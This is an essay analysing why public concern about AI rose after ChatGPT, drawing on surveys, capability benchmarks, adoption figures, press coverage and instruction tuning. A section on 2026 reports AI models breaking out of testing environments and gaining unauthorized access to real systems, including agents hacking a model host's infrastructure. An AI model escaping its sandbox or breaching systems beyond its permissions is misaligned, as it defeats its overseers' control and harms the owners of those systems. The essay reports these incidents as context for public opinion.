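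Some outsiders agreed with the builders. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called ChatGPT a "flashy demo" and "not a particularly interesting scientific advance", according to Malay Mail's *ChatGPT*, a news agency report from February 2023. LeCun worked for a competitor and had long been sceptical of language models, so his view is weaker evidence than the same judgement from OpenAI.

Experts' familiarity with the models may also have led them to misjudge what the public would see. Agarwal said that people who work on the models all the time forget how surprising they can be to everyone else. Schulman and Altman could compare ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most members of the public could only compare it with the voice assistants and customer-service bots they had used, so they saw an enormous jump, even though most of the underlying progress had happened over the previous two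 or three years.

### The case for a real jump

Improved capability explains the rise in alarm better if the improvement was GPT-4 rather than ChatGPT. GPT-4 came out in the middle of the period when Americans grew more concerned about AI, and METR's figures suggest it was the larger improvement.

GPT-4 also stayed ahead for an unusually long time. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* calls it "a genuine outlier at launch" and reports that it led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months, and the median lead since February 2024 has been about seven weeks.

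But the length of a lead depends on the competition as well as the size of the jump. Few companies could train such a large model in 2023, and many more could later. Claude 3 Opus also overtook GPT-4 by less than one point, far less than the uncertainty in either score, so the exact length of GPT-4's lead is a little arbitrary.

More importantly, GPT-3.5 also led for about a year. No model in Epoch AI's extended data beat its score between March 2022 and the release of GPT-4. It scored almost 9 points higher than the best earlier model, Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing, a slightly larger margin than GPT-4's 7 points. Yet for most of that year the public did not become more worried, so a large and lasting lead is not enough to cause alarm, at least when few people can see it.

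A different defence is that a modest gain can matter a lot if it crosses a threshold of usefulness. METR's curve shows how this could happen. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is between four and six times shorter than the length at which they succeed half the time. If we take a factor of five, β in the formula comes to about 0.86. Now suppose a model succeeds at some task half the time, and its successor has a horizon four times as long, as GPT-3.5 had compared with GPT-3. The successor's chance of success is

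1 / (1 + (1/4)^0.86) ≈ 77%

With a ninefold increase, like the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the chance would be about 87%. Someone who gives up on a tool that fails half the time might keep one that fails a quarter of the time. This person would go from ignoring the tool to using it every day, even though progress on the underlying scale would look smooth.

GPT-3 was unreliable enough that if OpenAI had put a free chat window on the 2020 model, many people would probably have found it briefly amusing and then forgotten about it. Some minimum of ability was surely necessary for the public alarm of 2023.

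But we can only locate the threshold afterwards, from people's reactions. The threshold also varies by task and person, so the crossing should be gradual across a population. If ChatGPT was above the threshold, GPT-3.5 must have been at or near it in March 2022. Altman told StrictlyVC that OpenAI had kept trying to persuade other companies to build a chat product on its models, and that they "wouldn't quite do it". The ability was available for months while the public saw little of it, which suggests that capability made the alarm possible but something else determined its timing.

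### More capability, the same concern

The years since 2023 are a harder test, because AI has improved far more since GPT-4 than it did between GPT-3 and GPT-4. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon 25 times as long as GPT-4's, according to Epoch AI. The best score on Epoch's index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154, which is 28 points above GPT-4. That gap is four times the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

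Public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put them at up to 27 hours, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's previous tasks were unreliable above 16 hours, so it had to write new, harder ones, and the 27-fold increase is therefore only approximate. Even so, horizons have grown several hundredfold since GPT-4, compared with 36-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

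Concern in the Pew surveys barely changed over roughly the same period, though it should have risen a great deal if worry simply rose with capability.

One objection is that the measured progress exaggerates what people experience. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. At 80% success, estimates based on the benchmarks were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap matters less here than it does for forecasting how soon AI will replace researchers, since even much slower progress than METR measured would have been large beside the jump between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But it helps explain how someone could use AI every week and not notice that horizons were doubling, because a person who wants a recipe or a polite email gets little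 extra from a model that can also do a day of programming.

The other objection is that Pew's question may no longer detect change. Pew asks which of two feelings is stronger, not how strong each one is. Someone who was slightly uneasy in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times. Better models could also have made people both more worried and more excited, leaving the balance unchanged. A question with degrees of worry, like Monmouth's, would be a better test.

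I don't think this can rescue the simple version of the explanation, because the question still had room to move.

In June 2026, 46% of respondents were still either mostly excited or equally excited and concerned, so nearly half could have moved to the more worried answer. The question could also still detect changes in opinion, since concern rose among adults under 30 and fell among people aged 50 to 64. If better models were what worried people, it is hard to see why concern fell in the older group.

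A weaker version of the explanation is still possible. People may react once, when they first realise what AI can do, and later improvements may only confirm what they already expect. That would fit a jump in alarm in 2023 followed by a plateau. It would also mean the timing depended on when people found out what AI could do, and GPT-3.5 had been available to developers for more than eight months before most people did.

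## Did free access and fast adoption make the difference?

### How quickly people took up ChatGPT

Sam Altman announced ChatGPT in a tweet that linked to the sign-up page. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that more than a million people used it within five days, while Facebook had needed ten months to reach a million. OpenAI's executives were surprised. Early testers hadn't known what to talk to the chatbot about, and the company had nearly dropped the project. Altman said in January that he would have expected about a tenth as much hype.

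Free access to ChatGPT depended on investors who were willing to cover OpenAI's losses. Altman estimated the computing cost of each interaction at a few cents, and OpenAI was projecting a loss of about $545 million for 2022 on revenue of less than $30 million. In January 2023, Microsoft agreed to invest as much as $10 billion more.

The best-known adoption figure is an estimate by the Swiss bank UBS, reported by Reuters, that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly active users in January 2023 (Hu, 2023). That would have made it the fastest-growing consumer application at that point. TikTok had taken about nine months to reach that number and Instagram two and a half years.

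UBS relied on traffic estimates from the analytics firm Similarweb, which showed ChatGPT averaging about 13 million unique visitors a day in January, more than double the December level. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits* describes the UBS estimate as based "in part" on the firm's data.

Turning daily visitors into monthly users requires an assumption about how often the same people come back. Over 31 days, 13 million visitors a day adds up to about 403 million user-days. If there were 100 million users, each visited on about four days, which is a plausible average for a new website. An average of eight days would mean only about 50 million users, and an average of two would mean about 200 million. Some people probably used both a phone and a laptop, and Similarweb may have counted them twice. Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly reached 100 million users in January* describes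 the chatbot as only "on pace" for 100 million, after 57 million in its first month.

In a Pew survey in mid-March, 14% of American adults, or about 36 million people, said they had used ChatGPT. That makes a worldwide total of 100 million by then easy to believe, though it doesn't confirm the January figure. Even half that many users in two months would have been extraordinarily fast growth.

In July 2023, *Has the ChatGPT bubble burst?* (Gordon, 2023) reported that traffic to ChatGPT had fallen for the first time. Pew's survey at the end of that month found concern at 52%, so Americans were still much more worried than they had been the previous December, even though the chatbot's growth had stalled.

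### Two routes from access to alarm

Free access could have caused alarm by letting people try ChatGPT themselves. Someone might ask it for a letter that would have taken them an hour, get it in seconds, and start to wonder what their own work is worth. If this was the main cause, worry should have risen most in the groups that used ChatGPT most, and users should have become more worried than non-users.

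Free access and fast adoption could also have caused alarm through news and conversation. Journalists write about a free system that millions of people use, and families discuss it, so someone who has never used it may hear that pupils are using it to cheat. If so, worry should have risen among non-users too, and it should have followed awareness of ChatGPT more closely than use of it.

### Most of the newly worried had never used ChatGPT

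American surveys from 2023 fit the news explanation much better. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023) reports that 14% had used it as of 13–19 March. Pew's *Most Americans haven’t used ChatGPT* puts the share at only 18% as of 17–23 July. Concern about AI had risen by 14 points since December 2022.

It is possible to work out the most that direct experience could have contributed. Suppose ChatGPT's users had been as concerned as everyone else in December, when 38% of adults were mostly concerned. The other 62% of users could then have changed their answer:

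0.62 × 18% ≈ 11 points

So even if ChatGPT had alarmed everyone who tried it, about 3 points of the rise would have come from people who hadn't tried it. It didn't alarm every user, so non-users must have contributed much more than that.

Concern rose by 16 points among Americans aged 65 and over and by 13 points among those under 30, although the older group was far less likely to have used ChatGPT. Among people who had heard of it, 5% of the older group had used it by July, compared with about 40% of the younger group. Even if every older user had become worried only after trying it, direct experience could explain at most 5 of the 16 points, so at least two-thirds of the rise came from people who had never used it.

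Awareness of ChatGPT grew much faster than use. In March, 58% of adults had heard at least a little about it. According to the July report, 24% of those who had heard of it had used it, as had 18% of all adults, which implies that roughly 75% had heard of it by then (18 ÷ 24). Awareness rose by about 17 points in four months, while use rose by 4.

Three and a half months after the launch, 42% of American adults had heard nothing at all about ChatGPT, so news coverage that winter can't have made them worried about it. If news of ChatGPT caused much of the rise in concern, much of that news probably reached people in the spring or summer.

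Non-users may also have learned about ChatGPT from people they knew. If the 14% who had used it by March had been spread evenly across the population, someone with ten close acquaintances would have had a 78% chance of knowing at least one user (1 − 0.86¹⁰). Users were concentrated among the young and well educated, so the chance was lower for, say, a retired factory worker. But rapid adoption meant that many people who never used the chatbot could hear about it from a colleague or a grandchild. That wasn't true of GPT-3 while developers were still waiting for access.

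### Does using a chatbot make people more worried?

Using ChatGPT may still have made some people more concerned about AI. The strongest evidence is the YouGov poll in which frequent users of AI tools were far more likely than non-users to be concerned about AI ending humanity. But YouGov noted that people who never used AI were also less concerned about some other possible causes of extinction. Using a chatbot shouldn't make people more afraid of other catastrophes, so part of the gap probably reflects what kind of people the frequent users were.

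Other comparisons point the opposite way. University graduates and men were more likely than others to have used ChatGPT, and in August 2023 Pew Research Center found that both groups also tended to view AI's effects in specific areas more favorably. For example, 46% of graduates thought AI was doing more to help than to hurt doctors in providing good care, compared with 32% of people without a degree. The exception was privacy, where 59% of graduates thought AI did more harm than good, compared with half of people without a degree. Graduates may have liked new technology before ChatGPT existed, so these figures don't show that using it reassured them.

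Studies that follow the same people over time are more convincing. Miyazaki and colleagues did this on Twitter and found no change in the tone of people's posts about AI after they first mentioned a generative tool. That is some evidence against a strong effect in either direction, although mentioning a tool isn't the same as using it and people don't post everything that worries them.

Most users found ChatGPT at least somewhat useful. In March, 35% of them told Pew that it had been extremely or very useful, 39% called it somewhat useful, and about a quarter found it of little or no use. A useful chatbot can still be frightening, particularly to someone who earns a living by writing the same sort of text, but few people seem to have felt threatened themselves. In July, only 19% of workers who had heard of ChatGPT expected chatbots to have a major impact on their own job, while more than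 half of the adults who had heard of it expected a major impact on software engineers, graphic designers and journalists.

People may well have been right that other jobs were more exposed than theirs. But their expectation of upheaval in those jobs seems more likely to have come from the news than from trying the chatbot in their own work.

Pew Research Center found that 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT by early 2025, about twice the share in the summer of 2023, while the share concerned about AI overall stayed at about half. This counts against fast adoption as an explanation for the alarm, unless people react only while a system is new to them. In that case, surprise would explain the alarm, and the number of users would be only a rough measure of surprise.

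Young adults are a partial exception. By early 2025, 58% of people under 30 had used ChatGPT, and concern has since risen most in that age group. Perhaps using AI does make people more worried, but only after a few years, when they see what AI means for the jobs they hoped to get. However, young adults' concern dipped slightly between 2023 and 2024, when their use was presumably also growing, so the relationship between use and concern is not simple.

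### How free access kept ChatGPT in the news

By January 2023, Kahn thought everyone was suddenly talking about how AI might upend their jobs, companies, schools and lives. Over the previous decade, AI had improved a lot of everyday software without exciting many people outside the industry. Axios' *How ChatGPT became the next big thing* similarly argued that month that most of the earlier work had taken place out of public view. People were only now glimpsing how capable AI had become, which the article called "awe-inducing — and terrifying".

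These are journalists' impressions, but they fit the tenfold growth in coverage that Ryazanov and colleagues measured. They also suggest why the coverage continued. AlphaGo's match ended after a week, leaving little to report, but ChatGPT remained available, and journalists had another story each time an institution had to respond to it.

Schools are a good example. Students were using ChatGPT for homework within a day of its release, according to Kahn. Newspapers soon speculated that teachers would be unable to detect cheating and that universities would have to change their exams. New York City's education department blocked the chatbot on school networks in January 2023 and reversed the decision in May. MIT Technology Review had listed cheating among the possible misuses of GPT-3 in 2020, but hardly any pupils could get access to the model then. Free access to ChatGPT made cheating an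 immediate problem for teachers and gave parents who had no interest in AI a reason to pay attention.

The contest between Microsoft and Google gave business reporters a separate story to cover. Google handled more than 90% of the world's internet searches and Microsoft's Bing about 3%. Search had brought Google $120 billion in the first nine months of 2022. After ChatGPT's release, Google reportedly declared an internal "code red", and Microsoft was said to be planning to build the chatbot into Bing. Google feared losing money, which is not what worries most of the public. But readers could reasonably infer that something important had happened if it alarmed one of the world's most powerful companies, and some may have disliked the idea of large companies rushing out a technology they didn't fully control. Pollsters don't seem to have asked about this, so the effect on public worry is a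 guess.

Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything ◕‿◕*, studied how companies, well-known technologists and the press together built up the excitement. Bareis looked closely for recurring metaphors and storylines in the websites of six chatbots, including old versions of ChatGPT's page; public statements by 17 prominent figures such as Altman, Elon Musk and Bill Gates; and 86 New York Times articles published between November 2022 and August 2024.

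OpenAI's site displayed the invitation "Ask me anything!" Bareis argues that this encouraged people to mistake a program that predicts text for one that knows things. Google, IBM and Mistral presented their chatbots more soberly on their sites. Famous technologists raised expectations further, often by mixing praise with fear. Musk called ChatGPT "scary good" and said that dangerously strong AI was not far off. The press then covered the chatbots' strange behaviour, the rivalry between the companies and, eventually, the experts' warnings of catastrophe.

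The New York Times, more than the companies' leaders, presented the competition between technology giants such as Microsoft and Google as a "battle". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the newspaper that talk of a "race" and "being first" sometimes worried him. Pichai had an obvious interest in sounding responsible, but the example suggests that journalists weren't just repeating what the companies told them.

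The study explains more about how the coverage worked than about why the public was alarmed. Bareis selected the 86 articles from 866 search results, concentrating on those about what chatbots could do. The study didn't compare them with coverage of GPT-3 or AlphaGo, or measure how readers reacted. Bareis also defines hype as exaggerated and implausible, and counts the warnings of catastrophe as hype, which prejudges whether people had good reason to worry.

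The press was probably also eager for dramatic AI stories before 2022. The New York Times had put AlphaGo on its front page and written about GPT-3 at some length, and the Guardian had asked its readers whether GPT-3 scared them. Free access to ChatGPT gave journalists a steady supply of events in ordinary places like classrooms and offices, which they had lacked in 2020.

### The systems that came just before

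Several systems released or reported on in 2022 shared some of ChatGPT's features. They all came between Pew's first two surveys, which found almost no change in concern, so none seems to have measurably alarmed the American public.

Newspapers around the world covered Google's LaMDA chatbot in June 2022, when the public could not use it. Blake Lemoine had told The Washington Post that it was sentient, and Google rejected the claim and put him on leave. A story about a machine that had become conscious seemed more alarming than anything in the first reports about ChatGPT.

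But almost all the experts journalists consulted thought Lemoine was mistaken, and readers couldn't talk to LaMDA to judge for themselves. When ChatGPT came out, people who doubted what they had read could try it or watch someone else do so. Free access may have had the underrated effect of making news about AI easier to believe, which could add to public alarm even if using ChatGPT unsettled few people directly.

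In mid-November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT's release, Meta opened a free public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientists that was trained largely on research papers. Users quickly got it to write authoritative-sounding nonsense, and Meta took the demo down within days, after fierce criticism. Few people outside science had time to notice it, so we can infer little from it about how the public would have reacted to wider use.

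Three months before ChatGPT, Meta released a general chatbot called BlenderBot, which Bareis describes as a flop. Free access therefore doesn't guarantee fast adoption, even for a company far better known than OpenAI was. BlenderBot gave false answers, but Bareis points out that ChatGPT did too, so false answers alone can't explain why BlenderBot failed. ChatGPT was presumably also useful or entertaining enough for people to want to show it to their friends.

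Image generators did cause alarm, but mainly among artists. Stability AI made its Stable Diffusion model free to download in August 2022, and OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 to everyone the next month. Around the same time, an image made with Midjourney, a similar system, won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, which angered many artists. The use of their work as training data also angered them, and was the main complaint of illustrators in the Twitter study.

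The artists' reaction suggests that free access can quickly alarm people when a system competes directly with their work. Seeing what strangers could now produce for free was enough to alarm most of them, even if they never used the generators. Other people could enjoy the pictures without feeling they had lost anything. ChatGPT threatened a much wider range of work, because a great many people write as part of their job.

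ChatGPT was arguably the first of these systems to combine free access, a very large number of users and a plausible threat to ordinary work. But we can't conclude that public alarm required all three, because there are only a handful of cases to compare and ChatGPT also differed from the others in other ways, including its tone and conversational design.

### Alarm about unreleased models in 2026

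Events in 2026 test the opposite case, because the public couldn't use the AI models that most concerned insiders. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported a round of warnings from people in the industry but said the subject "hardly registers in the White House and Congress".

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's agents had hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A source told Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that the incident began a broader change in how the labs thought about safety. In September, a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic, publicly accusing the leading companies of gambling with people's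 lives, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down.

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The article drew on more than two dozen sources. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

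Alarm among elites evidently doesn't depend on public access. But these employees had access themselves, and many had seen the models misbehave in tests. In a sense they are the clearest example of people becoming alarmed through direct experience, though direct experience doesn't explain the public's alarm in 2023 well.

The November story reached well beyond the technology press, as TMZ's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026) brought it to readers of celebrity news on the same day. But no pollster seems to have published a survey taken since then. September is a better test of whether the public also became alarmed, because several polls followed the summer's incidents and the resignation at Anthropic. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers both everyday harm and human survival. Landymore's *The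 Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers with those from 2023.

| Pollster | What respondents said | September 2026 | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives | 53% | 55% (March 2026) |
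| Quinnipiac University Poll | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | no comparable figure |
| Politico, in Landymore | At least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | about two-thirds | no comparable figure |
| YouGov | Concerned about AI ending humanity (liberals) | 61% | 42% (2023) |
| YouGov | Concerned about AI ending humanity (conservatives) | 44% | 45% (2023) |

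Americans' answers about everyday harm show no sign of a reaction to the news of the models' escapes. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good was about the same in September as in March, before the escapes became news.

The figures on human survival are high, but it is hard to tell when they rose, because YouGov's comparison covers more than three years. The increase among liberals may have come well before the summer of 2026. The lack of any increase among conservatives is also some evidence against the idea that news of rogue models frightened people, since both groups presumably heard it. Perhaps Americans had begun to interpret news about AI through their politics, as they do with many other subjects.

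Some polls suggest a quicker response. YouGov published an American poll from 18–21 September under the headline *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings about the technology. In October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that eight in ten Americans wanted their government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

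These polls are not equally reliable. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five American surveys and left out polls that let anyone join the panel, because such polls can be badly biased. YouGov's panel is of this type. The problem matters less for trends within one pollster's results than for exact percentages, but it is a reason to be careful with the rise among liberals. All five surveys, including one from October 2026, found more negative than positive views of AI.

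The answers also don't suggest that people simply adopted the insiders' fears. In the Politico poll, only 26% thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt, and 48% wanted to pause development. But 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in those leaders. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and only 33% chose AI agents acting on their own, even after a summer of stories about models escaping from tests.

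The public's response in 2026 therefore looks modest and uneven. We also can't infer from it how people would have reacted to an unreleased model before ChatGPT, because by 2026 most people had used a chatbot or knew someone who had. In 2022, readers of the LaMDA story had little to compare it with except films and clumsy voice assistants. Four years later, a reader who learned that OpenAI was afraid to release a model could imagine a much more capable version of the chatbot on their phone.

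## Did the chat format make the difference?

GPT-3 and ChatGPT came from the same line of models, but a beginner who tried both could easily have taken them for unrelated technologies. GPT-3 continued the text people gave it, while ChatGPT replied to it. If this change caused the alarm, we would expect people to worry even about chatbots that aren't very capable.

### One request, three models

In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* showed how two models responded to the request "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 produced similar requests, such as one to explain the theory of gravity to a 6-year-old. It had learned to predict what text comes next, and such a request might well come from a list of exercises. InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, wrote that people went to the moon and took pictures so that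 everyone could see them.

ChatGPT would presumably have given an answer similar to InstructGPT's, but the user could then have asked why the astronauts floated or told it to use shorter words.

For its launch post, OpenAI (2022) asked both InstructGPT and ChatGPT about the time Christopher Columbus came to the United States in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506, then played along and imagined the visit. In another example, a programmer pasted in code that wasn't working. ChatGPT asked whether there was more of it, and suggested a likely fault after the programmer replied. OpenAI picked these examples to show off its newer models, so they don't show how often each model behaved this way.

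People could imitate a conversation with GPT-3, but it took some effort. The technology publisher O'Reilly called GPT-3's public interface usable but clunky. It said ChatGPT remembered what people had said, so they didn't have to paste it in again.

### How instruction tuning works

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to help train GPT-3 to give good answers. The contractors first wrote example answers to about 13,000 requests, some of which they made up and others that came from OpenAI's customers. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers.

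Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to each of many other requests. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs in which one answer beats another. The researchers used such pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score. They adjusted it until the difference between two scores predicted which answer people would prefer:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

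Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%.

In the last step, the tuned GPT-3 answered about 31,000 more requests without any human answers to copy. The reward model scored each attempt, and training made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The researchers also penalized GPT-3 for drifting too far from the version that had imitated the contractors, because it could otherwise have learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of giving better answers.

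The contractors preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. InstructGPT's answers also contained made-up information about half as often as GPT-3's on tasks where the answer should have used only information in the request.

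A second group, who had supplied none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often as the contractors did, which suggests that the contractors did not prefer it simply because it was trained to their own taste.

OpenAI reused this method for ChatGPT, converting the InstructGPT data into dialogue and adding the trainers' sample conversations. Liam Fedus, who worked on the chatbot, told Heaven that the conversational data had "a big positive impact". According to Jan Leike, raters also judged the model on behavior specific to an assistant, such as whether it asked a question when a request was unclear. This worked only partly, and OpenAI admitted at the launch that ChatGPT usually guessed what people meant instead of asking. The company doesn't seem to have published any test that separates the effect of the dialogue data from that of the chat window.

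### Interface or capability?

OpenAI described instruction tuning as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that people could bring out only with careful prompts. Tuning used less than 2% as much computing power and data as the original training, which limited how much it could teach the model. On this view, tuning changed the model mostly by making its existing abilities easier to use, as a better interface would.

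The InstructGPT results support this view only in part. Ouyang and colleagues also gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples that got it into the habit of following instructions, and InstructGPT's win rate fell from 85% to 71%. The formula above can turn these rates into gaps in score, if we assume that the raters' preferences followed it:

ln(0.85 / 0.15) ≈ 1.73

ln(0.71 / 0.29) ≈ 0.90

Good prompting therefore closed roughly half of the gap. The researchers couldn't get the rest of the improvement out of GPT-3 with that prompt, although a better one might have closed more of the gap.

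A test of two GPT-3.5 models shows that how much a new model improves on an old one can depend on how the user writes the prompt. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared text-davinci-002 with its successor, text-davinci-003, at sorting 250 Yelp reviews into positive, negative and neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, the older model got 91.6% right and the newer one 87.2%. Without examples, the newer model's accuracy was more than 30% higher than the older one's, and about the same as the older model had achieved with examples.

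The newer model would have seemed much better to a beginner who simply asked, but slightly worse to an expert who supplied examples. The decline is more believable because Scale AI had provided human feedback for training the newer model and so had an interest in praising it.

This may be why standard benchmarks showed so little difference between ChatGPT and earlier models. Researchers usually know how to prompt a model well, so their scores mostly reflect what it can do for a skilled user. ChatGPT also worked for people without that skill. For most people that was a real gain in capability, even if a specialist would call it better usability.

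### The model that came out two days earlier

The closest model to ChatGPT without the chat format was text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT. Both belonged to the GPT-3.5 family, and OpenAI trained both with a reward model. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the venture capital firm a16z that the models on the API and ChatGPT were "fundamentally the same technology".

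| | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 28 November 2022 | 30 November 2022 |
| Where people used it | The API, or a web page called the Playground that required no coding | A chat page |
| Cost | $0.02 per 1,000 tokens (about 750 words), after a limited free allowance | Free |
| Earlier messages | Users had to keep them in the prompt | The chatbot kept track of them |
| Human training data | Ratings of answers | Ratings of answers, plus sample conversations |

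GPT-3 was easier to try than the API's reputation suggests, because anyone with an OpenAI account could type a request into the Playground and read the result. TechRadar's *GPT-3 is making even more art obsolete* called the Playground free, although the newsletter Why Try AI explained that new users got only a limited number of free tokens.

Those who tried text-davinci-003 were impressed. Within a day or so, people on Hacker News had it explain relativity in rhyme, and then in the style of John Keats. TechRadar wrote that some people feared such a model would take paid work from writers, a complaint many would soon make about ChatGPT. But OpenAI had "quietly released" the model, and Spencer (2022), in *GPT-3 Keeps Evolving even Before GPT-4 is Announced*, remarked on 30 November that not many publications had covered it. ChatGPT had a million users by the following Monday.

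OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had been out for only two days when ChatGPT, which was free and easier to use, replaced it in the news. With a few more months, it might have found a larger audience.

InstructGPT had more time to attract public attention. It became the default model on OpenAI's API in January 2022, after more than a year of testing, so people could type an instruction and get a sensible answer for ten months before ChatGPT came out. Few people outside the technology industry did. But InstructGPT was weaker than ChatGPT, so this comparison is imperfect for a different reason.

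Price alone is unlikely to explain much of the difference, since a 300-word answer from text-davinci-003 cost less than a cent. Having to open an account on a site meant for developers, and eventually enter payment details, probably put off far more people than the price. The chat window was also easier to understand, because nearly everyone with a phone knows how to answer a message. An empty page that continues any text is confusing to someone who has never seen one.

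In Stratechery's 2025 *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman recalled that developers kept trying to chat with the models in the Playground, though OpenAI hadn't built it for that. At the time, the only business that had really taken off on the GPT-3 API was writing advertising copy. Altman also agreed that texting was what young people mostly did.

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also recalled that the company had planned to introduce its chatbot with GPT-4. He worried that people who met GPT-4 and the chat interface at once would feel that a machine had passed the Turing test, so OpenAI released the chat interface first, with the weaker model. He was speaking more than two years later, but his account suggests that he expected the combination to startle people more than either part would alone.

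None of this evidence measures alarm. Pew found no rise in concern in mid-December, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so the comparison with text-davinci-003 can help explain only why so many people noticed ChatGPT, not what later worried them.

### Chatbots that alarmed hardly anyone

If conversation were enough to cause alarm, Meta's BlenderBot 3 should have caused some in August 2022. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot as large as GPT-3 that could also search the internet and had a long-term memory, neither of which ChatGPT offered at launch. Meta let the public try it on a web page, although the page worked only in the United States, according to The Decoder's *Blenderbot 3* (2022).

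Meta AI (2022) required visitors to its chatbot to be over 18, to acknowledge that the bot was for research and entertainment only, and to agree not to provoke it into making offensive statements. The bot still made offensive statements. Meyer (2022) covered Meta's defence of the bot's occasional anti-Semitism under the headline "It is painful to see some of these offensive responses", and Fortune (2023) later recalled a "barrage of bad press" about answers that were incoherent, offensive or full of conspiracy theories.

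Critics of BlenderBot 3 mostly objected to Meta's judgement and the bot's behaviour. They thought the bot was bad, which gave them little reason to fear that AI was becoming too good. Few people used it, either. Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reported 70,000 conversations in the first few days, while ChatGPT attracted more than a million users in about the same time. Even Meta's Yann LeCun called BlenderBot boring, according to Tiku's (2023) Washington Post article, *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT*.

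Many chatbots came before BlenderBot 3. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the first well-known one, ELIZA, in 1966. Its most famous script imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning people's statements into questions. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016, the week after AlphaGo's match in Seoul, and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post racist messages. Fedus told Heaven that there had been so many attempts at a general-purpose chatbot that the odds seemed against ChatGPT.

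Voice assistants are a better test because so many people used them. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011 and Amazon launched Alexa in 2014, and within a few years many millions of people were at home asking a machine for the weather or telling it to set timers. There is no sign that this caused a jump in worry comparable to the one in 2023, though pollsters seldom asked about AI in those years.

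So the chat format was not enough by itself. ChatGPT could do far more in a conversation than any of these systems. It could write an essay or a cover letter on request, and it could usually act on a correction. The chat window probably mattered because it let people discover what ChatGPT could do without learning anything first.

### Does talking to a machine make people fear it?

Conversation could also have caused alarm more directly, by giving people the impression that the machine had a mind. Weizenbaum saw how easily this happens. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalled that his secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and must have known it was only a program, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

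Later experiments suggest that people need even less encouragement. *The Media Equation* (1996), by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, describes studies in which people applied the rules of polite behaviour to ordinary computers. Participants who had just worked with a computer rated its performance more favourably when they gave their ratings on that computer than when they gave them on another one. They may have been polite out of habit, without believing that the computer had feelings.

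Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 Americans for *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024), and about two-thirds thought ChatGPT might have at least some degree of conscious experience. People who used it more often were more likely to think so. Using the chatbot may have changed their minds, or people who already thought of it as conscious may have enjoyed using it more.

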